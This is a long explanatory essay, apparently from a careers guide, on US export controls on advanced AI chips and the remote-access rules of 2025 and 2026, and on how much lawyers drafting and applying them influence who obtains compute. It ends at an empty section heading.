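# Export control and national security law careers in compute governance

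## The law on AI chip exports and the lawyers who apply it

Export controls are laws that require government permission before certain goods, software or technology go to foreign places or persons. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on dual-use goods, which are goods with both civilian and military uses, such as advanced AI chips. BIS draws its authority mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) and exercises it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR, 15 CFR parts 730 to 774).

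Since October 2022, BIS has used these regulations to limit the computing power, or compute, that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. The rules first covered the chips themselves, and in November 2026 BIS extended them to remote access, which means using chips over a network without possessing them. Government lawyers help write the rules and bring cases under them, while lawyers in law firms and companies decide whether a particular sale may go ahead. The case for treating these jobs as careers in AI governance rests on the claim that one lawyer's work can change who obtains compute, compared with what would have happened without that lawyer.

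### Following one shipment

Suppose a server maker in Taiwan takes an order for servers holding 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The buyer is a cloud company registered in Singapore that wants the servers for its data center in Malaysia. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the H100, and TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes it. The finished servers never enter the United States.

BIS's guide to the regulations, *Steps for Using the EAR*, lists five facts that determine an exporter's duties: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do. Before considering these, the lawyer has to ask whether the servers are "subject to the EAR". US-origin goods are subject to the regulations wherever they are. Foreign-made goods can be too, because of what they contain or the technology used to make them.

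To apply the de minimis rule, the lawyer works out what percentage of a foreign-made item consists of controlled US content. If the figure is at or below a set level, the item is not controlled under this rule, and the lawyer moves on to the foreign direct product rule. That rule extends US controls to foreign-made items produced with US technology, software or equipment, even if they contain no US parts. Under BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made AI chip is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of certain listed technology or software, or if it comes from a plant with a "major component" that is the direct product of such US technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so one such machine is enough.

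The US law firm Morgan Lewis counts more than a dozen versions of this rule in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), each with its own range of products and destinations or parties. The version for advanced computing once covered only certain destinations, along with companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. It now applies worldwide, according to Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chip designers and foundries depend on American design software and machines, so the lawyer for the Taiwanese server maker would almost certainly conclude that the servers are subject to the EAR.

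The next step is classification. Every controlled item has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which identifies the controls that apply to it. Exporters may classify their own goods or ask BIS to do it, but a wrong classification is no defense for exporting without a required license. Most advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090, and servers that contain them fall under companion numbers such as 4A090.

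Whether a chip belongs in 3A090 depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP). BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the definition:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, and neural networks consist largely of such steps. Bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers multiplied. The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts one multiply-accumulate as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the figure printed on the datasheet.

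For the H100, that figure is about 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. This equals about 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, which gives a TPP of 2 × 494.5 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The 989 already counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so doubling it again would be a mistake. The definition also requires the rate for dense matrices, not the rate Nvidia quotes for sparse matrices (those with many zero entries), which is about twice as high. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts.

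A chip falls under 3A090.a, the strictest part of the entry, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by the area of its logic dies in square millimeters) is at least 5.92. The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. Chips near a threshold are harder to classify, but the regulations require a foundry that ships an advanced logic chip to presume that it is a 3A090.a data-center chip. The foundry can rebut this presumption only in the ways BIS allows, such as with an attestation from an approved designer.

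The next step is to check the destination. Morrison Foerster reported that since November 19, 2026, advanced computing items have needed a license for countries in the EAR's groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Group D:5 lists arms-embargoed countries, including China. BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand to the destinations that require a license, citing the risk of diversion, which means controlled items reaching a buyer or use that the law forbids. So the shipment to the Malaysian data center needs a license. If the buyer were a qualifying company headquartered in the US, the seller could ship without a license and file a report.

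The lawyer also has to find out who the buyer is. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign parties to which it restricts exports, and a seller who ships to a listed party without a required license breaks the law even if the seller acted in good faith. Advanced computing items also need a license if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. BIS (2026) restated this requirement in guidance that May. If the Singapore company's ultimate parent were headquartered in Shenzhen, the same servers shipped by the same route would need a license.

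An end-use control requires a license because of what an item will be used for, whatever its destination. Older end-use controls cover weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence. The November 2026 rule added one for data centers. It applies when the exporter knows that the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in a D:5 country or Macau. An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. The Malaysian data center would exceed it by renting a little over three-quarters of the new chips to Chinese customers. Fewer chips would be enough if the data center already served some Chinese customers or had digital links to sister sites that did. The de minimis rule does not exempt exports from this control, which also covers a later change of use.

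Last, the lawyer looks for a license exception, a standing permission to export without applying for a license. Exceptions generally do not override the prohibitions based on end users and end uses. Few exceptions are available for 3A090 chips, and the one for chips that their makers do not market for data centers does not cover the H100, so the seller must apply for a license.

How BIS reviews the application then depends on the chip, where it ships from and where it is going. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some sales to China and Macau. The change covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, limits that an H100 meets. Among other conditions, an independent laboratory in the United States must test each shipment, and total shipments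 of the product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers receive. The new policy applies only to exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. An H100 sent from Taiwan to Shanghai still faces a presumption of denial, and so does one sent from California to a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

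### What counts as knowledge

Several of these questions depend on what the exporter knew. According to Morgan Lewis, item-based controls and the Entity List apply to a company regardless of its knowledge, while many end-use and end-user controls apply only if it had "knowledge".

The EAR definition of "knowledge", reproduced by the legal blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement, covers positive knowledge and also "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will occur. The authorities may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of facts. A sales manager who suspects that a Singapore company is a front, and therefore does not ask, may have knowledge in the legal sense. The definition dates from 1996, but according to Morgan Lewis, a July 2025 settlement was the first to base a corporate penalty on awareness of a high probability.

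In practice the inquiry is about "red flags", which BIS describes as abnormal circumstances suggesting that an export may be bound for an improper use, user or destination. Examples in its 2025 guidance on AI chips include a customer that will not disclose where its parent company is headquartered and a data center that cannot confirm it has the power and cooling to run the servers it has ordered. Morgan Lewis warned clients that a signed statement from the buyer may not be enough to overcome these red flags.

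A related rule, General Prohibition Ten, forbids anyone to buy, finance, store, transport, use or service an item with knowledge that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. A bank that lends against the Malaysian servers, or a warehouse that stores them for a week, can therefore break the law without exporting anything.

### Who does what

BIS writes the regulations, decides license applications with other agencies, and investigates violations. Its lawyers work in a separate office, the Office of the Chief Counsel for Industry and Security (OCC-IS), which is part of the Commerce Department's legal staff. According to the Department of Commerce's *What OCC-IS Attorneys Do*, they draft legal documents, review policy and regulatory texts that BIS prepares, and work with its special agents to enforce the EAR. They also coordinate with lawyers at the Departments of Justice,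 War, the Treasury, Energy and State. Besides chip exports, the office handles restrictions on imports that threaten national security and on foreign technology in US communications supply chains.

BIS can impose civil penalties and take away a company's export privileges, but only the Justice Department can prosecute crimes and seek prison terms. It takes cases with evidence of willful or knowing misconduct. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* notes that the civil and criminal investigations often run in parallel. A company may receive document preservation notices, administrative subpoenas and requests to interview its staff within a short time, and its lawyers must answer the civil inquiry with the criminal one in mind.

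Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) administers economic sanctions, and the department leads the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investment in US businesses for security risk. Both bodies deal mainly with money and ownership, but their decisions can affect chips. For example, BIS's January 2026 conditions for sales to China restrict remote access by certain Russia-linked people on an OFAC list. Treasury officials were also directly involved in the chip rules of November 2026.

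Law firms work for the companies that the rules bind. They classify products, trace ownership, prepare license applications, conduct internal investigations, and defend clients against BIS and the Justice Department. They also try to shape the rules. Morrison Foerster told clients to consider sending BIS comments on key issues that included the 12,000,000 threshold and the method for adding up linked data centers, and it called some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier data-center deals "contestable". Such alerts also advertise the firms' services, which gives the firms some interest in making the law look difficult, although this area of law is difficult already.

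Lawyers inside chip, chip-equipment and cloud companies apply the law before anyone in government sees a transaction. They decide which sales can go ahead and which need a license or further checks. They also write contract terms that let the company audit customers or suspend service, and set procedures for handling red flags. The law firm Morgan Lewis advises data centers to adopt a "high probability" protocol, a fixed set of criteria for judging suspicious facts consistently. The firm concedes that many of these judgments will be wrong. If an in-house lawyer stops a sale, there may be no license application or public record of it.

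### The claim of unusual leverage

The argument that these lawyers have unusual leverage over diffusion, the spread of frontier AI and the computing power behind it, rests on four claims: advanced chips come from few suppliers, the chips can be counted and controlled, the control operates through legal text and legal decisions, and few lawyers specialize in this area of law.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues, is an early statement of the points about suppliers and counting. It compares compute with the other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, which people can copy easily and share undetected. Chips are physical objects, so a government can detect large collections of them, deny particular users access to them, and measure how much computing they provide. Their production also depends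 on a handful of companies. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC fabricates most of them, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the lithography machines that the most advanced factories need. A rule that binds those companies therefore affects nearly everyone who wants the chips. TPP is a practical result of the same reasoning, since it lets a regulator measure a chip's performance and set a threshold for controls.

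Lawyers matter here because the reach of chip controls depends on how legal text is interpreted. For example, BIS's interpretation of the word "export" helped determine who could use the world's best AI hardware. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 concluding that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that reading in 2014. The opinion still stood when the chip controls arrived in 2022. In Wiley's account, until November 2026 the controls did not bar a data center abroad from renting out chips to customers in places where exporting the chips themselves would have required a license.

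The 2009 opinion is good evidence that legal interpretations matter, but weaker evidence that an individual lawyer has much influence, because another lawyer might have reached the same conclusion from the same regulations.

*Technical governance*, from the careers organization 80,000 Hours, gives a related example. US policymakers agreed on the aim of the 2022 controls, but within months Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a chip with the same underlying design and one specification changed just enough to fall below the legal threshold. On this account, reaching political agreement is easier than settling the details, and the results depend on whoever settles them.

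The 80,000 Hours guide also argues that governance work has too few qualified people, so each additional one matters a good deal. But the guide is about people with quantitative and computing backgrounds. Applying the same argument to lawyers requires separate evidence, since the United States has no general shortage of lawyers. The supposed shortage is of lawyers who know the EAR well, understand the chips, and are willing to work where the decisions are made.

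### Three rival views

One view is that political leaders make the decisions and lawyers, however skilled, only write them down. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of some AI chips to approved customers in China, and about five weeks later BIS issued a rule implementing the decision. When BIS (2026) released its remote-access rule in November, it said that the National Security Council, which is the president's forum for security policy, and the Treasury had directed the work and written the text. People who take this view believe that if one lawyer declines to draft a rule or drafts it badly, the White House will find another, and the chips will still go to the buyers the president has chosen.

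A second school holds that the controls leak, or that they speed up the development of Chinese substitutes. Smuggling cases support the first claim. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the Justice Department's Operation Gatekeeper, a network exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of AI chips to mainland China and Hong Kong, allegedly relabeling them and passing them off as "adapters". Defendants in another case allegedly shipped chips through a California company formed 20 days after BIS began to require licenses for those chips. The argument about substitutes assumes that the controls do work for a time. On this view, a Chinese AI company that cannot buy from Nvidia buys from a Chinese chipmaker instead, and the revenue and practice help that chipmaker improve its products, until the United States has lost both the market and the means of control. If either argument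 is right, even skilled legal drafting and enforcement may change little in the end.

The remaining objection is that controls harm US industry or raise the risk of conflict. Lost sales leave less money for research at the companies whose lead the controls are meant to protect, and foreign buyers who fear a sudden license requirement will look for other suppliers. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it was abandoning the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, it said, according to Morrison Foerster, that the rule could hinder US innovation and complicate diplomacy with partner countries. The worry about conflict is that if China's government believes the US means to hold China back permanently, it has less reason to cooperate on anything else, including AI safety. If China can no longer buy Taiwan's best chips, it also has less to lose from a war over the island. People who hold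 this view can accept the whole argument for leverage and still think that a lawyer who makes the controls more effective is using that leverage to do damage.

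## What the published rules show about the drafting of chip controls

BIS publishes its rules in the *Federal Register*, the US government's daily journal. A published rule has a preamble, in which the agency explains the change, and regulatory text, which amends the EAR and binds exporters. Lawyers read both closely. Several disputes over AI chips began because the preamble and the regulatory text did not match, or because BIS dropped a rule without dealing with the provisions it had replaced.

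### From the first controls to the Diffusion Rule

The October 2022 controls covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing performance and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia changed the data-exchange speed of its chips to keep selling to China. In October 2023, BIS dropped the data-exchange limit and adopted TPP and performance density, which a designer cannot reduce without making the chip slower or larger. In its summary, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described the 2023 package as closing loopholes and told readers to expect updates at least annually. A clause in the package that later caused trouble required a license for sales to companies headquartered in China or another D:5 country, even when they operated elsewhere.

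The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 15, 2025 was far more ambitious and sorted the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners could obtain chips with few restrictions, while China and the other D:5 countries could obtain almost none. Most of the world fell in between, subject to licensing and national quotas.

The rule also controlled AI models themselves for the first time. A new classification, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of the largest unpublished models, those trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. BIS adapted the foreign direct product rule to cover weights produced abroad by treating a data center as a factory. Foreign-made weights came under the EAR if the "plant" that produced them, or a major component of it, was a controlled chip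 or server, according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025). If a French company had trained a large enough model in Paris on Nvidia chips, the model and any fine-tuned version of it would have fallen under US jurisdiction.

BIS also set numerical allowances in the rule. Under one exception, a seller could send a single buyer up to 26,900,000 TPP of chips (about 1,700 H100s) a year without a license.

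Chip companies objected to the rule's content and to how the administration had produced it. In formal comments, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US industry's trade body, complained that officials had sent the rule for publication in the administration's last days without formal industry consultation. SIA (2025) called the rule "poorly calibrated" and uninformed by accurate data. The association has an interest in opposing a rule that limits sales, but the rule did appear just five days before President Biden left office.

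### The licensing gap

The rule took effect at once, but exporters did not have to comply with its licensing requirements until May 15, 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Two days before that date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months.

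The Diffusion Rule replaced the older list of destinations with a worldwide license requirement. A worldwide requirement automatically covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, so the separate clause about Chinese-headquartered companies abroad became redundant. Once BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, it was unclear whether anything still required a license for that subsidiary, and in 2026 this became an open dispute.

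On the reading that favored sellers, the only license requirement in the regulations was one that BIS had publicly disavowed. The regulations still contained a review policy for sales to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad, but a review policy tells officials how to judge an application and does not require anyone to file one. A company could also argue that punishing exporters for relying on the agency's announcement would be unfair.

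In BIS's reading, it had abandoned the Diffusion Rule's additions but kept the earlier license requirement. The text in force still covered every destination, and a promise not to enforce a rule does not repeal it. BIS could also point to its January 2026 rule, which "maintains" a presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered buyers outside China (Federal Register, 2026). That presumption would make little sense if those buyers needed no license.

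BIS seems to have the better reading of the text, though the sellers have the stronger argument on fair notice. At the end of May 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that such sales needed a license, and in November it wrote the requirement back into clear regulatory text. Morrison Foerster described "a lack of clarity" since May 2025 about which parts of the Diffusion Rule remained valid. BIS would have avoided the dispute by including one sentence in a 2025 rule to restore the old clause.

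### The January 2026 rule, condition by condition

The January 15, 2026 rule requires an exporter to make nine certifications to get case-by-case review of a sale to China. The exporter must support each certification with evidence, and BIS may check the certifications by any method it chooses.

The performance limits are a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory, which often limits how fast it can run a large model. The preamble names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD rates the MI325X at about 1,307 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 1,307 × 16, or roughly 20,900, and its bandwidth is 6,000. The TPP limit is therefore less than 1 percent above the MI325X's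 TPP. Officials appear to have chosen the chips first and then set the limits to fit them. Nvidia's next-generation B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000.

According to the rule's summary, a chip must also have been commercially available in the United States when BIS published the rule. That condition would prevent Nvidia from designing a new chip to fit just under the limits, as it did after 2022. But the regulatory text omits this condition and refers only to how many units the exporter has shipped to US customers. Under that text, the main obstacle to a purpose-built chip is the volume limit, because the company would first have to find American buyers for it.

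BIS also worded the volume limit in two ways. The preamble caps the quantity of a product shipped to Chinese customers at 50 percent of the quantity shipped to American customers, and a client note from the law firm Pillsbury repeats that version. The regulation compares amounts of TPP, counted from the product's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the application. For a single chip model, the choice of measure makes no difference because every chip has the same TPP, but the period matters a good deal. A company that had sold a million H200s to American customers over two years could count all of them and send 500,000 to China, even if American demand for the chip had since collapsed.

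The regulation is also unclear about which exports to China to count. The relevant sentence begins with a limit to the product in the application, but then refers to the TPP of "advanced-node" circuits exported to China, which is a broad category. Counting only that product seems the better reading, but a cautious exporter would ask BIS before relying on it.

The exporter must also certify that its sales to China will not delay any US order for its advanced chips or divert foundry capacity from chips of similar or better quality meant for US users. Almost no sale could meet a strict reading of this requirement, because the foundry could always have used the same production line for something else. Under a looser reading, the exporter needs only to forecast that its American orders will arrive on time. BIS decides which reading applies when it reviews the application, so the lawyers and licensing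 officers who handle the first few cases have real discretion.

The laboratory that tests each shipment must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the deal. The preamble allows the laboratory to test a sample it selects from each batch. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, which suspends the easier review policy for every exporter that uses that laboratory.

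The last group of conditions concerns the customer. The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and its procedures for screening users. It must also list any intended remote users with headquarters or an ultimate parent in any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. A buyer that rents out computing power needs BIS's agreement before it transfers model weights trained on the chips to an end user not disclosed in the license application. Through these conditions, BIS could regulate remote access and weight transfers for these buyers, even though in January 2026 it had no general control on remote access and was not enforcing 4E091, its control on model weights.

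### The government's share of the revenue

None of the nine certifications concerns payment, although payment was part of the political deal. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. When President Trump announced in December that H200 sales could go ahead, he said the government's share would be 25 percent.

ECRA is an obstacle to any such arrangement because it forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with the submission, processing or consideration of an export license application. Critics of the August agreement argued that a payment made to obtain a license is plainly connected with the application. They also cited the Constitution's Export Clause, which bars taxes on exports. The Supreme Court has allowed charges that match the cost of a service to exporters, but a percentage of revenue is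 not based on the cost of reviewing an application.

The case for the arrangement depends on narrow readings. Its defenders argue that a company that pays after a sale is not paying for "processing", and that a company that agrees to pay has not been taxed. The first argument is a reasonable reading of the fee provision. The second is weaker, because the companies could not make the sales without the government's permission.

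The administration then took another route. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the January rule coincided with higher US tariffs on semiconductors defined by the same performance thresholds. The rule allows case-by-case review only for exports from the United States, and the laboratory must test the chips inside US customs territory. Since Taiwanese factories make most of these chips, a seller has to import them before sending them to China, and the government can tax that import. A challenger could argue that a duty on goods that enter only to leave again is in effect an export tax. The rule doesn't show whether BIS wrote the testing condition to catch cheating, to create a taxable import, or both.

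### The suspended Affiliates Rule

A subsidiary of a company on the Entity List is a separate legal person, so a listed Chinese company could avoid the restrictions by buying through a new subsidiary. The Affiliates Rule, which BIS published on September 30, 2025, would prevent this by automatically extending the restrictions to any business in which listed parties own at least 50 percent.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule for one year in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to January 10, 2027. As of early December 2026, the rule is still suspended, and companies have to prepare for it without knowing whether it will apply in January.

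The notice also shows that public comments may have little influence. BIS had received comments on the Affiliates Rule but did not consider them when it extended the suspension, and said it would consider them in later rulemaking. The notice gives two publication dates for the original rule, ten days apart. The error has no legal effect, but such errors suggest that officials draft these texts quickly.

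The suspension matters less for AI chips than for other goods because the chip controls already cover subsidiaries based on where their ultimate parent is headquartered. It matters more for buyers in countries such as those that trade with Russia, where the listed owner may not be headquartered in a Country Group D:5 country.

### The November 2026 rule

After the tier system ended, BIS turned to narrower measures for particular countries. It issued a rule on the United Arab Emirates in July 2026 and put a much larger one into effect on November 19. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the later rule is 132 pages long. It officially regulates "Super Intelligence" chips because an executive order has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in its text.

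The central provision, a new section 744.24 of the EAR, imposes an end-use control on chips for data centers with Chinese customers. According to the preamble of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it applies to data centers "wherever located". The test is where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a data center in Norway can need a license while one in Malaysia may not under this section. Johnson's article instead describes the restriction as covering data centers in arms-embargoed countries.

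The "ultimate parent" wording prevents a Shenzhen company from renting chips through a Singapore subsidiary. But a company can move its headquarters, and a Chinese investor can hold a large minority stake without becoming a parent. The preamble seems to account for the second problem. It directs data centers, foundries and exporters to investigate any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the D:5 countries or Macau. This is much wider than the test for whether they need a license, so compliance lawyers will collect facts about ownership that do not determine whether a license is needed but could count as red flags.

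The control applies to a "significant" volume of computing power, defined by a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP. Exceeding it takes 759 H100s, but only about 334 of the newer B200s. In *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, the economist Garcia Herrero (2026) considers the limit low enough to cover almost any AI data center.

BIS justifies the threshold as a level of computing power that can be used to train or run advanced models, but this overstates its usefulness for training. If 759 H100s ran continuously at 40 percent of their peak rate, a reasonable figure for large training jobs, they would perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. At that rate, they would take more than ten years to reach the 10^26 operations that once defined a controlled model under 4E091, though they could run or fine-tune existing models much sooner. The threshold makes more sense as a precaution against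 many small clusters than as an estimate of what frontier training requires.

To try to stop companies from splitting their capacity between sites, BIS counted "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. The preamble is less clear about how to treat a data center with several customers. Some passages refer to a significant volume for "an entity" and others to volumes for "companies". If each customer had a separate allowance, a data center could serve ten unrelated Chinese firms with 700 H100s each and need no license under section 744.24. BIS probably intended the threshold to be a total for the site, which is how Morrison Foerster describes it.

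BIS exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it considers them a smaller security threat. But the same chips can train a language model, and a data center operator cannot easily tell which a customer is using them for, so much will depend on what evidence of use BIS accepts.

The second main part of the rule is the license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Sellers must file monthly reports to use the exemption for US-headquartered buyers, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption applies only to this country-based requirement, so an American cloud company in Malaysia that rents more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese firms is still subject to section 744.24.

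The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. The rule also leaves foundries and chip packagers with fewer ways to show that a chip designed in one of the restricted countries is not a data-center chip.

Mustaffa (2026), in *Sudden chill amid a boom*, reported that within days backers were reassessing their data center projects in Malaysia, which had attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of the year. Their reaction is evidence that the wording affects investment, but it doesn't show how much computing power the wording will keep from Chinese companies.

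Finally, BIS repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including ECCN 4E091. Model weights no longer have their own classification, so the French company in the earlier example would no longer be subject to the special rule for foreign-made weights. BIS kept the license exception that lets companies send chips to private firms abroad for manufacturing and storage. It also kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, which the Diffusion Rule had introduced with the phrase "any location worldwide". Although the administration denounced the Diffusion Rule, it now relies on this provision for jurisdiction over chips made in Taiwan.

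### Control of the chip, not of the cloud service

BIS did not declare that renting computing power to a Chinese company is an export. ECRA gives BIS power over the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items, which include chips, but an hour of computing time is a service. Such a declaration would also have required BIS to abandon its 2009 opinion on cloud computing. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the new rule narrows that position without entirely overturning it.

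So the rule depends on the chip and on what the exporter knows about its use. For chips already delivered, it relies on the EAR's definition of an in-country transfer, which includes a change of end use within a foreign country. If a Malaysian data center that served only local banks begins renting most of its chips to a Chinese AI company, it has "transferred" them, even though the servers haven't moved.

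This solution is clever but limited. Chips that never left the United States have not been exported, and an in-country transfer by definition happens in a foreign country. A Chinese company that rents computing power in a Virginia data center therefore appears to fall outside section 744.24. The licensing policy is also milder than the one for direct sales. BIS will review applications under the new section case by case, while a Chinese company that wants to own the same chips in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial.

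The Remote Access Security Act would remove the need for this indirect approach. It would add remote access to the activities BIS can control under ECRA, so BIS could require a license for the cloud service itself, wherever the chips are. Representative Michael Lawler, the New York Republican who introduced the bill, told Congress that existing physical controls do not apply to remote access. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), the House had passed the bill by mid-November. Senators were considering other proposals to let Congress review licenses for sales to China, have Commerce track chips, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match US limits on equipment for Chinese chipmakers.

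Anyone who wants to challenge the November rule could cite the bill and argue that Congress would hardly need to grant BIS the power to control remote access if BIS already had it. The government would answer that section 744.24 controls only shipments of chips and changes in their use, not remote access, and the drafters seem to have chosen the wording with that answer in mind.

The answer works less well for data centers that were already serving Chinese companies before November 19. They have not changed how they use the chips, so it is hard to identify any export or transfer for BIS to license. The rule nevertheless gives them 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Those that do not will "face future export restrictions". This sanction is unusual, since one would expect civil penalties for an ordinary breach of the EAR. The drafters may have threatened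 to cut off later shipments because they doubted whether continuing an old service was a breach.

Morrison Foerster's objection to the rule's claims concerns these earlier deployments, in which Chinese-headquartered companies had remote access to AI data centers. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". Wiley says the old controls did not bar such access. If Wiley is right, operators who made these arrangements before November acted lawfully, and suggestions that they broke the law could hurt them with lenders, customers and prosecutors. Their lawyers therefore have good reason to object on the record now. Public comments are due by January 19, 2027, about a month before the license deadline, so operators will probably have to apply before BIS has responded to any comments.

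### Little help from the courts

In most areas of US regulation, a company in this position would sue. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires agencies to publish a proposal, consider comments and delay the effective date, and it lets courts strike down arbitrary rules. ECRA exempts BIS from those requirements, which is why the January rule, the extension of the Affiliates suspension and the November rule all took effect without prior comment. It also exempts BIS from the Act's provisions on judicial review, so a chip company cannot ask a court to set aside a threshold because BIS explained it badly.

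A company can still argue in court that a rule violates the Constitution, which is why the Export Clause matters in the revenue dispute, or that BIS has clearly exceeded the powers Congress gave it. Courts rarely accept the second argument. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington considered it in a case brought by Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company on the Entity List, and declined to block the listing. A challenge to the November rule would probably have the best chance if it involved data centers whose use of the chips had not changed, because the link to an export or transfer is weakest there. But a company that depends on BIS for its next license may prefer not to sue.

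All this makes it more important to get the wording right before publication. Courts may take years to settle the meaning of an ambiguous environmental rule, but BIS usually settles the meaning of a chip rule itself, in guidance or in its answer to a license application, and companies adjust their sales accordingly. This supports the claim that government drafters have leverage, but it also means that their mistakes are subject to few outside checks.

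### Who chose the words

BIS credited the November rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which was unusual. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

Shortly before publication, however, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the process who said Commerce was completing the rule. The two accounts are compatible, since Treasury and White House officials could have decided the substance while Commerce staff fitted it into the EAR. Each department also had reason to care about credit and blame at the time. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for suspected diversion, and ABC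 News reported that President Trump acknowledged tension between the departments. A press release issued in those circumstances is reasonable evidence of who directed the work, but it doesn't reliably show who wrote a given sentence.

If the statement is accurate, Commerce lawyers lost control of the most important chip rule in nearly two years. A lawyer who wanted to influence it would have needed to work at Treasury or the National Security Council, or be known to people there. Commerce would still have had a good deal to do, because the rule amends ten parts of the EAR and depends on terms that BIS has defined over decades, such as "knowledge" and "transfer". The rule's contacts for policy and technology questions work at BIS, which will also decide the license applications and answer the comments.

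The published rules do not show how the drafting work was divided. They name contacts and signatories, but the earlier drafts, other agencies' comments and counsel's advice remain confidential. Good drafting does not prove that a lawyer wrote a provision. An engineer may have proposed the 12,000,000 threshold, and a political appointee may have insisted on the exemption for recommender systems. Some of the most important wording was reused. The phrase about companies "headquartered in, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in" a D:5 country or Macau appears in the Diffusion Rule, in the January 2026 rule and in section 744.24, so whoever drafted the November rule took its central test from drafters who worked for a previous administration.

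## What staffing, licensing and budget records show about the Commerce Department

Published rules do not name their drafters, but the Commerce Department's job notices describe the work it expects of its export-control lawyers. Audits, annual reports and budget documents give figures for BIS, the bureau these lawyers advise. These figures count licensing staff, agents and applications but not lawyers. They still help show where a lawyer could affect the supply of chips.

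### The work of an OCC-IS attorney

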